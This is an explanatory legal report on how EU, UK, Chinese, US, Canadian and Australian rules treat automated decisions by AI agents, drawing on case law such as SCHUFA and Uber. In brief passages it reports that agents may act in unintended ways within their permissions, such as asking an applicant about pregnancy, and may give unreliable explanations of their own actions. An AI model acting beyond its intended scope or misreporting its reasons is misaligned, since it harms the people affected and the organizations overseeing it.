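# How the EU, China, US states and others regulate automated decisions by AI agents acting for organizations

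## AI agents, delegated decisions and the main legal regimes

Automated decision-making means using a computer to reach a decision about someone, with or without human involvement. Lenders have scored applicants this way for decades, and tax and welfare offices have long used software to work out what people owe or receive. Organizations now also give such work to AI agents, which are AI systems that receive a goal, plan the steps themselves and act through tools such as email, databases or payment systems. A delegated decision is one that an organization has the right to make and has handed to an agent, whose output or action takes effect for the organization. For example, the agent might turn down a job applicant, stop a benefit or sign a contract.

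Legislators in Europe, China and North America regulate automated decisions, but few wrote their rules with agents in mind. Even Colorado's statute of May 2026 is built around software that produces an output. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists predictions, recommendations, rankings and scores that help someone make a decision. An agent produces such outputs too, but it also chooses the steps that lead to them and acts on the result.

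### How an agent differs from a scoring program

A lender can use a scoring program or an AI agent to help with loan applications. The scoring program takes in an applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns a number, such as 612. A loan officer then decides what the number means and writes the letter. An agent receives an instruction such as "clear today's applications within our lending policy". It might open the first file, find no payslip and email the applicant for one. It might then look up the employer in a company register, run the scoring program, check the result against the policy, refuse the loan, send the refusal and close the file. Nobody at the lender specified these steps in advance, and with the next applicant the agent may skip the register and ask for a bank statement instead.

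*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy from solution autonomy, terms it credits to earlier work by Erik Miehling and others. Goal autonomy is the power to set the aim, which only the human user has. Solution autonomy is the power to choose the means, which the user grants to the agent. The lender wants the queue cleared in line with its lending policy, and the agent decides whom to email, what to look up and in what order.

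Because of solution autonomy, the lender cannot list in advance what its agent will do. Reed and colleagues reject the comparison between agents and staff, whose actions firms also cannot list in advance but have always answered for. They think an agent is harder to predict than an employee because it imitates causal reasoning and so may mistake a correlation for a cause. It may also tolerate far more risk than the firm that uses it, and its explanations of its actions are unreliable.

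Osmond and Jego's *Mind the Gap* (2026) puts more weight on engineering. In their account, an agent can do only what its written instructions and tool access allow, so if it reads personal data it did not need, a developer failed to restrict its access. They are right about the outer limits, since an agent without an email account cannot email refusals. But an agent can still act in unintended ways within those limits. The lender's agent needs email to do its job, and with email it can ask an applicant whether she is pregnant, which no one told it to do and which a simple access setting would not prevent. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) accordingly treats an agent's authority as something organizations must define and keep enforcing as the system changes.

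Osmond and Jego surveyed eleven regulatory instruments and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI. The EU's AI Act, the bloc's general statute on artificial intelligence, does not define "agent" either. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) call this a deliberate choice, since the Act's broad definition of an "AI system" already covers agents. China comes closest to a definition. Guidelines that three government bodies issued in May 2026 describe agents as systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", as worded in Xinhua's English report, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), but the guidelines are policy, not statute.

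Osmond and Jego think the missing definition matters a great deal. They argue that a small, old model running in a loop with write access to a database is much more of an agent than the most advanced model that only writes text, so rules aimed at "advanced" models miss the danger. This criticism applies less to rules that regulate decisions than to rules that regulate models, because a rule on refused loans covers the refusal whatever software produced it. Nannini and colleagues similarly argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field in which it works, the actions it takes in the outside world and the people whose rights it affects, and hardly at all on its internal design.

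### Advising, deciding and executing

An agent advises when it prepares a recommendation and a person makes the decision. It decides when its own output determines the outcome. It executes when it carries out the decision, for instance by sending a refusal or blocking a payment. Software executed decisions long before agents existed. A payroll system, for example, pays whatever salary a manager has set. An agent can also decide without executing, for example when a lender holds every refusal letter overnight so that an officer can withdraw it. Reed and colleagues describe an AI as fully autonomous when it both makes decisions and carries them out without human approval.

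An agent's decision binds the person affected when the organization has power over the matter and routinely lets the agent's output stand as a use of that power. A benefits office has this power from statute. An employer has it because the job is the employer's to give, and it doesn't need an applicant's consent to reject them. A company that buys parts has no such power over a supplier. It needs the supplier's agreement, which creates obligations on both sides. The agent itself holds no power in any of these cases, but a claimant whose money fails to arrive must either appeal or go without, whether an official or an agent changed the status in her file.

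Laws use different terms for decisions important enough to regulate. The EU and UK rules cover decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Colorado regulates "consequential decisions" on matters such as work, credit, housing, health care or public benefits. California uses the term "significant decisions" for a slightly shorter list.

When a person approves whatever an AI agent proposes, it is hard to say whether the agent is advising or deciding. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that reviewers will stop exercising judgment. Lawmakers have dealt with this in two ways. In the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the rules on automated decisions apply to solely automated ones, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement. For that involvement to be meaningful, the person must have the authority, information and time to change the outcome.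 Colorado's lawmakers instead chose a test of material influence, which covers automated outputs that play a real part in a decision even if a person makes it.

### Controllers, providers and deployers

Data protection law and the AI Act use different names for the organizations involved with an agent. Under data protection law, the controller decides why and how to process personal data. Under the AI Act, the provider supplies an AI system and the deployer uses it. If the lender buys its agent from a software company, the software company is the provider, and the lender is both deployer and controller. A lender that builds its own agent holds all three roles.

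Another company has usually trained the underlying language model. Osmond and Jego doubt that two roles, provider and deployer, are enough to cover this arrangement. Their example is a company that takes a freely available model, wraps it in software that lets it act repeatedly, and connects it to a live database. That company looks like a deployer, yet it has created the agent. Nannini and colleagues offer at least a partial answer. They note that the Act sets separate duties for the model and for the agent built on it, so the company that builds the agent can itself be the provider of a system.

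The terms differ between texts. In Colorado's statute, the supplier is a "developer". Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for a firm in the middle of the chain that adapts a model for others, and "user" for the organization that is the deployer under the AI Act.

### Forms of legal control

Article 22 of the GDPR bans solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions. The UK dropped most of that ban in February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The AI Act also has a list of forbidden uses, which grew on 2 December 2026. The additions concern non-consensual sexual images of people and material depicting child abuse, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and do not affect delegated decisions.

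A reserved decision is one that a person must take, even if software helps prepare it. China's guidelines, which the newsletter Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full, call for separating decisions that only the user may take, decisions that need the user's authorization, and decisions that the agent may take alone. The user is the person or body the agent serves. If that is a benefits office, the rule leaves the final decision to the office and gives the claimant no protection.

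China requires certain online services to register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, a duty known as algorithm filing. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls the rules containing this duty the country's first dedicated regulation of recommendation algorithms, although according to Han Kun (2024), a Chinese law firm, they also cover decision-making algorithms. The 2026 guidelines envisage filing, testing and product recalls for agents in sensitive sectors.

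Duties on the system apply to the software as a whole, regardless of what it decides about any one person. The provider must test and document it, and the deployer must monitor it and keep its logs. Some regimes also require a written impact assessment before use, which covers whom the system may harm and what the organization will do about it.

The person affected by an automated decision holds the rights around it. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* requires the controller to tell people about solely automated significant decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Colorado and California each provide their own combination of notice, access and human review.

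Responsibility for an AI agent's act depends on attribution, the legal rule that treats the act as that of a particular person or organization. A model law from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, attributes contracts made by an automated system to whoever uses the system, unless the other party should have noticed that the system was acting in an unintended way.

Solution autonomy weakens some of these controls more than others. A filing or an impact assessment describes an agent before it starts work, and the agent may then take steps that nobody described. Inspection after the event also becomes less useful, because Reed and colleagues argue that a single breach offers little insight into whether the same agent, or a similar one, will repeat it. Rights and attribution are weakened less because they apply to the outcome, such as a refused loan, whatever steps the agent took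 to reach it. However, rights help only a person who learns of the decision and has the time to fight it.

### The regimes in December 2026

Two of the regimes in the table apply only to public bodies. In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process limits how government may take away a benefit. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, also sets conditions for federal agencies that use AI in high-impact decisions. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments and sets stricter requirements for decisions with greater impact.

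| Regime | Main instrument | Form of control | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | GDPR, Article 22 | Ban with exceptions; rights around the decision | Yes, since 2018 |
| EU | AI Act | Bans; duties on the system | Bans: yes. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems: from 2 December 2027 |
| UK | UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Rights around the decision; a narrower ban, mainly for sensitive data | Yes, since 5 February 2026 |
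| China | Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Rights around the decision | Yes, since 2021 |
| China | Algorithm Recommendation Provisions | Filing; duties on the system | Yes, since 1 March 2022 |
| China | Agent guidelines | Reserved decisions; filing in sensitive sectors | Policy since May 2026, not binding law |
| Colorado | SB 26-189 | Rights around the decision; documentation duties | No, duties start on 1 January 2027 |
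| California | Regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act | Rights around the decision | No, duties start on 1 January 2027 |
| US government bodies | Due process clauses; memorandum M-25-21 for federal agencies | Rights around the decision; duties on the system | Yes |
| Canada (federal government) | Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Impact assessment; human involvement for high-impact decisions | Yes |

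Several of these dates moved during 2026. The EU's first substantive amendment of the AI Act entered into force on 27 July and, according to the National Law Review, delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in employment, education and credit assessment, from August 2026 to December 2027. Data Protection Report (2026) notes that market surveillance authorities still gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and that providers and deployers must still support their staff's understanding of AI. An EU employer that uses an agent now must therefore consider Article 22 of the GDPR, but the AI Act's most detailed duties will not apply until December 2027.

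Colorado's new law on automated decisions looks likely to take effect on 1 January 2027 as planned, despite business opposition to the date. The state repealed its 2024 AI Act before it had applied and enacted the narrower SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that month that a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI could delay the new law. The attorney general's October draft rules kept the 1 January date. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as the starting date for both Colorado and California.

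### Three example agents

The three agents below are hypothetical, but they do ordinary work. Nannini and colleagues list recruitment agents that screen CVs, rank candidates and draft rejection emails among the most common types in use.

An employer uses Agent A, which it bought from a software company. The agent reads job applications, ranks the candidates, questions some of them by chat and marks others for rejection. A recruiter sees the marked names in batches of fifty, with a one-line reason for each name, and approves a batch with one click. The agent then sends the rejections.

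A public benefits office uses Agent B to compare what claimants have declared with payroll and bank records. When the agent finds a serious mismatch, it suspends the next payment and sends the claimant a letter, without an official looking at the case first.

Agent C buys parts for a manufacturer. A manager gives it a quantity, a delivery date and a price ceiling. It emails suppliers, negotiates the terms and signs the contract electronically. The suppliers are companies, some of which negotiate through their own agents. The manager sees the contract after the agent has signed it.

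## Which acts count as a regulated decision

Agent A may carry out thousands of operations on one batch of job applications, such as opening files, comparing dates and drafting emails. Laws on automated decisions regulate very few of these acts, and whether an act is regulated depends mainly on its effect on the person concerned. The next section covers a separate condition, how much a human took part.

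### The effect that triggers each regime

| Regime | Effect that triggers it | Fields | Protects companies too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(1) | "legal effects" or similarly significant effects | Any | No |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | A legal or "similarly significant" effect | Any | No |
| China, Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | "major influence" on rights and interests | Any | No |
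| Colorado, SB 26-189 | A bearing on access, eligibility, selection or compensation | Seven | No |
| California, privacy regulations | "provision or denial" | Five | No |
| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | An effect on "legal rights, privileges or interests" | Federal administration | Yes |
| US due process clauses | Loss of "life, liberty, or property" | Government acts | Yes |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights or safety | Federal agencies | Yes |

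A legal effect under Article 22(1) is a change in someone's rights or legal status, such as the loss of a benefit or the end of a contract. "Similarly significant" is less clearly defined. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention". In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities added that an effect can qualify if it lasts, considerably alters a person's circumstances or choices, or shuts the person out of something. Mistakes about this threshold can be expensive. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to decisions under Article 22. China's Article 24 is just as open, since it names no fields.

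Colorado and California regulate only decisions in named fields. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* limits consequential decisions to education, employment, the lease or purchase of a home, financial or lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. California's list, as quoted by the trade publication PYMNTS, contains only financial or lending services, housing, education, work and health care. Refusing someone an insurance policy is therefore a regulated decision in Colorado but not in California. California also includes independent contracting, whereas Colorado covers only work that may lead to an employer-employee relationship.

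Colorado's wording is also broader. Its statute applies to any "decision, determination, or action" that relates to access, while California's regulations apply to a decision that results in "provision or denial". Suppose a landlord's AI agent leaves a tenant's application on hold for six weeks while it works through others. The hold arguably affects her access to housing, which would be enough under Colorado's statute, but the landlord has not yet provided or denied housing, as California's regulations require.

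Exemptions that affect banks differ between California and Colorado. California's privacy statute does not apply to personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. The law firm Wyrick Robbins' *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-Making Technology Regulations* notes that this takes some lending decisions out of the rules, even though lending is on the list of regulated decisions. Colorado's 2024 Act conditionally exempted some federally regulated entities, but Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the new law has no such exemptions.

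A list makes it easier for a company to know which decisions are regulated, but it leaves out acts that can do as much harm. For example, a list limited to areas such as credit, housing and health care would not cover an agent closing an email account that someone has used for twenty years. Article 22 of the GDPR could apply if the loss is serious enough.

### Why a credit score was already a decision

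The GDPR does not define "decision". The leading case on the word concerns SCHUFA, a private German credit bureau. SCHUFA assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and uses the group's past behaviour to predict how likely that person is to repay a loan. After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman, identified as OQ in the court papers, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

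Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that calculating a credit score can itself be a regulated decision. The judges divided Article 22(1) into three conditions: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated. For the third condition, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

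The remaining question was the meaning of "decision", which Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, identifies as the hard part of the case. The preamble allows a decision to "include a measure", and the CJEU concluded that the concept is broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Producing that result counts as a decision when it plays a "determining role" in granting credit.

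The judges also explained that if the score counted only as preparation, SCHUFA could escape Article 22 even when its score settled the outcome. OQ could not demand the logic behind the decision from SCHUFA, which would have made no decision. She could demand it from the lender, but the lender generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores, so neither firm could be made to explain the automated refusal.

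Under this reasoning, whether SCHUFA makes a decision depends on how its customers use the score. If one bank rejects every applicant below a cut-off and another treats the score as one factor among ten, the same score is a decision in the first case and probably not in the second. A credit bureau therefore needs to know how its customers use its scores before it can know its own legal position.

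### How courts and regulators have applied SCHUFA

The CJEU confirmed its reading in February 2025, in a case about the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, the judges again treated the calculation of the score as the automated decision, even though the phone company might be seen as the ultimate decision-maker. The small sum suggests that the threshold for a significant effect is fairly low, at least for a service as ordinary as a phone. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that in September 2025 Austria's data protection authority prohibited another bureau, KSV1870, from calculating and transmitting a complainant's scores for use in automated decisions without the complainant's consent.

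Janal (2026) argues in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* that most German civil courts have kept to their old case law and merely found new arguments for it. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, decided four cases in which consumers wanted SCHUFA to explain their scores. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the duty to explain applies if a score really decided whether a bank or shop would deal with the person. An appeal court in Dresden must now check this for each score. The Federal Court of Justice also doubted whether the duty covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. That doubt fits the CJEU's reasoning, because lenders never receive the base score and so cannot draw strongly on it.

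A score that does not count as a regulated decision is still subject to the rest of data protection law. The DSK's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a resolution of Germany's data protection authorities, confirms that a credit bureau needs a legal basis for scoring even where Article 22 does not apply. The same applies to every intermediate step in which an agent handles personal data.

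### An agent that drops a file at step 12

Suppose a lender's agent plans forty steps for a loan application. At step 7 it asks another firm's agent to verify the applicant's employer and receives the answer "not confirmed". At step 12 it closes the file. It never reaches the affordability calculation at step 25 or the letter at step 40, and the applicant hears nothing.

Closing the file is most likely the decision, because the applicant can no longer get the loan afterward. The lender sent no letter, but a refusal has the same effect on her whether or not the lender announces it. Colorado's statute lists the "communication of decisions" among the routine processes that do not normally count as consequential decisions.

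The SCHUFA reasoning can move the decision back to step 7. If the lender's agent closes almost every file with an unconfirmed employer, the verification plays the determining role and the closure only carries it out. This is hard to establish for an agent that chooses its own steps, because it may close one file over an unconfirmed employer and ask the next applicant for a payslip. The banks in the SCHUFA case routinely refused applicants with low scores, so the CJEU did not have to say whether an output is a decision when it determines the outcome in one case but not in most others. The German Federal Court's order to examine each score suggests looking at the individual file. If other courts take that approach, the agent's log will often be the main evidence of which step was the decision.

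Within one firm, whether step 7 or step 12 counts as the decision hardly affects responsibility, because the lender is the controller throughout. But it can affect the date of the decision, and Colorado's law will apply to consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. If the agent checked the employer on 30 December and closed the file on 2 January, the applicant's rights depend on which step was the decision. The closure is the more likely answer, because the statute treats a score or recommendation as something that influences a decision, and the employer check would be an influence of that kind.

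The choice matters more when two firms are involved. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the verification firm may have made a decision about the applicant even though it has never dealt with her. The law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* describes this as an extension of Article 22 to service providers that only generate a score. But SCHUFA was a controller, while a verification firm that only runs checks on the lender's instructions is normally a processor, the GDPR's term for an organization that handles data on someone else's behalf. The lender can then get the details from the firm and pass them on to the applicant, so the gap that worried the CJEU largely disappears. In that arrangement, the lender alone has probably made the decision.

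A longer chain is harder to deal with. Five agents from five independent firms might each contribute a small signal that would not lead to a refusal by itself. Since no signal plays a determining role, none of the four upstream firms makes a decision under the SCHUFA test. The lender at the end does, but it may be unable to explain a refusal based on other firms' combined outputs. The CJEU set out to close much the same gap in 2023, but its test does not cover this case.

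### Frozen accounts, prices, silence and payments

A bank's agent flags a transfer as possible fraud and freezes the customer's account. If the freeze lasts long enough for her to miss her rent, the effect is significant under the GDPR. The GDPR's preamble lists fraud monitoring among the purposes for which national law may authorise automated decisions, so EU lawmakers evidently thought such measures could be decisions. Colorado's legislators exempted "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention", along with controls against money laundering and various controls "required under state or federal law". If that last phrase applies to the whole exemption, a fraud filter that a bank runs by choice would remain regulated, but if it applies only to the controls, nearly every fraud freeze falls outside the law.

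The regimes differ more on personalised prices. Under the EU authorities' 2018 guidelines, a price can have a similarly significant effect if it is so high that it bars someone from a product or service. In Colorado's seven fields, a different price also counts if it is reasonably likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access. Setting a health insurance premium that drives a customer away could therefore be a consequential decision there, but setting a high price for a concert ticket could not. China's Article 24 separately forbids unreasonable price differences between individuals, with no need to show a major influence.

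A job candidate whom nobody contacts may have been the subject of a decision without knowing it. If Agent A ranks 400 people and the employer invites the top 20, the ranking has excluded the other 380, even if no one marked them as rejected. Recruitment is one of the examples in the GDPR's preamble, and Colorado's statute refers to "selection for" employment and counts ranking as a way of influencing a decision. The case is weaker if the agent stopped after 50 applications because the job was filled, since it never assessed the remaining candidates and it is difficult to say that it decided anything about them as individuals. A lost application is similar if a server failure caused it, unless the employer knows about the failure and leaves the candidate out anyway.

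Some acts do not look like decisions to anyone in the organization. Nannini and colleagues, who match common types of agent to EU rules, list Article 22 for recruitment agents but not for finance agents that trigger payments or customer service agents that process refunds. This is a sensible default, because paying a correct invoice does not resolve any open question. But an agent that withholds a month's wages because it cannot match a timesheet harms the worker as much as many formal decisions do. The terms "measure" in the GDPR and "action" in Colorado's law are both broad enough to cover this, and Colorado's test expressly includes compensation.

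Bills raise the same difficulty. A Bulgarian phone company sued a customer who had not paid, and in November 2024 the Sofia District Court referred the case to the CJEU. The referring court described the company's invoices as "automated decisions", according to EUR-Lex's *Case C-806/24, Yettel Bulgaria* (2025). The customer relied on Article 86(1) of the AI Act, which entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025). An ordinary invoice is a weaker candidate for a regulated decision than a refused loan, since it states a debt that the contract has already created. It is more like a refused loan if the software also chooses the fee.

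### Decisions about companies

Agent C's choice of supplier is not a regulated decision under any of the rules for private organizations in the table, even though it can ruin a small manufacturer. The GDPR protects the "data subject", who must be a natural person (a human, not a company). Colorado and California protect consumers, and China's Article 24 protects individuals. SCHUFA holds financial data on both companies and people, but the GDPR's Article 22 applies only to its scores on people.

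The boundary is less clear for small businesses. A sole trader is a natural person, so an agent's rejection of her bid may well count as a decision about her under the GDPR. A company is legally separate from its owner, even if it has only one. If a lender's agent refuses the company a loan because of the owner's personal credit history, the refusal is formally about the company, but the owner can argue that it significantly affects him too. His argument is stronger if he loses his income as a result.

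Rules for government decisions often protect companies as well as individuals. In the United States, due process protects the property of corporations as well as people, and M-25-21 refers to effects on an "individual or entity". Under Canada's Directive, a decision's impact rating takes into account the economic interests of entities. A company that loses a federal licence through an automated decision may therefore have procedural protection that it would not have if a private customer's agent dropped it as a supplier.

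Data protection law still applies to dealings between companies. The law firm Reed Smith warns companies in China that agents in sales and administration may collect personal information about vendors, employees and consumers. Agent C must therefore handle a sales manager's name and messages lawfully, but this gives her employer no right to contest the lost order.

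## How much human involvement takes a decision outside the rules

If a bank's AI agent recommends refusing a loan, and a loan officer reads the file, agrees and sends the refusal, Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover the refusal, because a person took a real part in the decision. Colorado's SB 26-189 will cover such a refusal from 1 January 2027, because the agent's recommendation helped to produce it.

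The table starts with the rules that a human reviewer can most easily take a decision out of.

| Regime | What brings a decision under the rules | Can human review take it outside? |
|---|---|---|
| UK intelligence services | No "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision" | Yes, even if nobody uses the opportunity |
| GDPR, Article 22 | "solely" automated processing | Yes, if the review is real |
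| China, Article 24 (right to refuse a decision) | "solely" automated decision-making | Yes |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | "no meaningful human involvement" | Yes, if the involvement is meaningful |
| California | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decisions | Yes, if the reviewer meets three conditions |
| New York City, Local Law 144 (hiring tools) | A tool substantially assists or replaces discretionary decisions | Yes, if the tool's output does not outweigh the other criteria |
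| US memorandum M-25-21 | The output is a "principal basis" for the decision | Yes, if the person relies mainly on other things |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | The output materially influences the decision | No, if the output still affects the outcome |
| Australia, Privacy Principle 1.7 | A program makes the decision or does something "substantially and directly related" to making it | No, if the program was a key factor |
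| Canada, Directive | The system assists or replaces human judgment | No |

### From "solely" to "substantially"

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The EU's data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines that a company cannot escape it just by having an employee click "approve". The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later summarized the position by saying that reviewers must not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation and need the "authority and competence" to go against it.

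The UK has since written this into the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's traits or likely behaviour. With Parliament's approval, ministers may specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement, so a future minister could rule out approval in batches, or allow it. The Act sets a far weaker test for the intelligence services. A decision falls outside the Act's rules for those services if an officer could have stepped in, even if no officer looked at the case.

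California's test is closer to the European one than the word "substantially" suggests. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output "to make a decision without human involvement". The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) first proposed a much wider test in its *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024), which also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision because its output is a key factor in it. The loan officer's refusal would have fallen under that draft, but it falls outside the final rules. Some critics thought even the narrower definition was too broad, but the agency disagreed in *FSOR Appendix B*, its published replies to comments.

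Colorado's definition requires that the output be more than a trivial ("non-de minimis") factor in the decision and that it affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or recommending something. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins considers this a higher threshold than the "substantial factor" test in the state's 2024 Act. Careful review by a loan officer does not by itself take a decision outside the definition. Her decision might fall outside it if she overrides the recommendation, or if she would clearly have refused the loan anyway, though the latter would be very hard to prove. The legislature also excluded software that only summarizes or organizes information for a human reviewer, as long as it produces no score, recommendation or other inference that influences the result. An agent that picks which documents the loan officer sees is a borderline case, because its selection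 can influence her decision without an explicit recommendation.

Colorado's older privacy law makes a finer distinction, between three levels of human involvement. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that a company must honour a consumer's request to opt out of profiling if the decision is "solely automated" or merely "human reviewed", but may refuse if it is "human involved". A bank would still have to honour the opt-out if a loan officer only glanced at the file.

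Australia's Privacy Principle 1.7 takes effect on 10 December 2026. It applies when an organization arranges for a computer program to use personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it. According to the government's explanation of the law, as restated by Governance Institute of Australia (2026), "substantially" means the program is a key factor in facilitating the human's decision, and "directly" means it has a direct connection with that decision. This test is almost the same as the one California dropped.

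Even a simple program can fall under the rule. Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* quotes an example from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, in which an Excel formula scores and prioritizes callers to a domestic violence service. The Governance Institute wanted the rule limited to programs that "think, act or learn autonomously", but HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* warns that ordinary software may be covered, even where a person makes the final decision. According to OAIC's *APP Guidelines Chapter 1* (2025), the rule applies to every decision from 10 December 2026, regardless of when the organization set up the program.

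Colorado's test covers outputs that carry only modest weight in a decision, while Australia's requires the program's part to be a key factor. But Australia's test is broader in other ways, because it isn't limited to listed fields and can cover a program that recommends nothing. Australia's rule also demands much less of organizations. According to the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2026), an organization must state in its privacy policy what kinds of personal information the program uses and which kinds of decision it makes or contributes to. The rule gives someone refused a loan no new right to have a person review the decision.

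### What makes involvement meaningful

The EU guidelines require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. California's conditions are similar. According to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, use it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

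The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (March 2026) gives the most detailed account of sufficient human involvement. The reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, and should have the ability to influence the decision and the discretion to alter it. They should also understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and consider the data behind the decision. The ICO expects all this for every decision about a person. Checking a sample does not count, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count either. In the ICO's example of sufficient involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the records before deciding to issue a warning.

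This guidance may still change. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and the older version stays available until the new one is final (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, expected a statutory code of practice on the subject by the end of the year.

None of these texts sets a minimum time per decision. Time matters indirectly, because a person cannot consider all the relevant data without enough time to read it.

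Agents make the conditions on information and timing harder to meet. The loan officer's file contains what the agent collected, so if the agent never asked for a second payslip, the officer will not see that one is missing. A person must also step in before the decision affects the applicant, but the agent may already have emailed the applicant, contacted their employer or closed their file as inactive. If the bank's approval screen shows only refusals, nobody reviews the closed files.

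### The Uber and Ola rulings

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided several cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. It argued that a team of employees in Kraków had examined the suspected fraud, and the lower court had accepted this in 2021.

The Court of Appeal considered the human part in Uber's account closures little more than a symbolic act, and treated the closures as solely automated decisions. Uber had failed to show what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and nobody had heard the drivers before closing their accounts. The court also treated the automatic assignment of rides, the calculation of fares, driver ratings and fraud probability scores as solely automated. Software plainly made those decisions, so the companies' main difficulty was the effect on drivers.

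The ruling on closed accounts is the more useful one for companies that have a person review an agent's decisions. Uber had a review team and a procedure, but it lost because it could not prove that the review was substantive. A log showing that an employee clicked "confirm" would not have proved this. The ICO now tells organizations to record how a person was involved in each decision.

### How people review machine decisions in practice

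Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested its consequences in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). In the experiment, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received advice from a discriminatory system and others from one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow both, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

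In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 occupations using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants also favoured that group in up to 90 percent of cases.

Participants in both studies knew they were in an experiment, with no real applicant and no manager watching the queue. Real reviewers might be more or less careful, because they have more reason to take care but much less time. The ICO's evidence from workplaces suggests that time pressure often outweighs the reasons for care. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment software, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* (2026). Most believed that their software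 only supported decisions. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent signs that hiring managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' answers.

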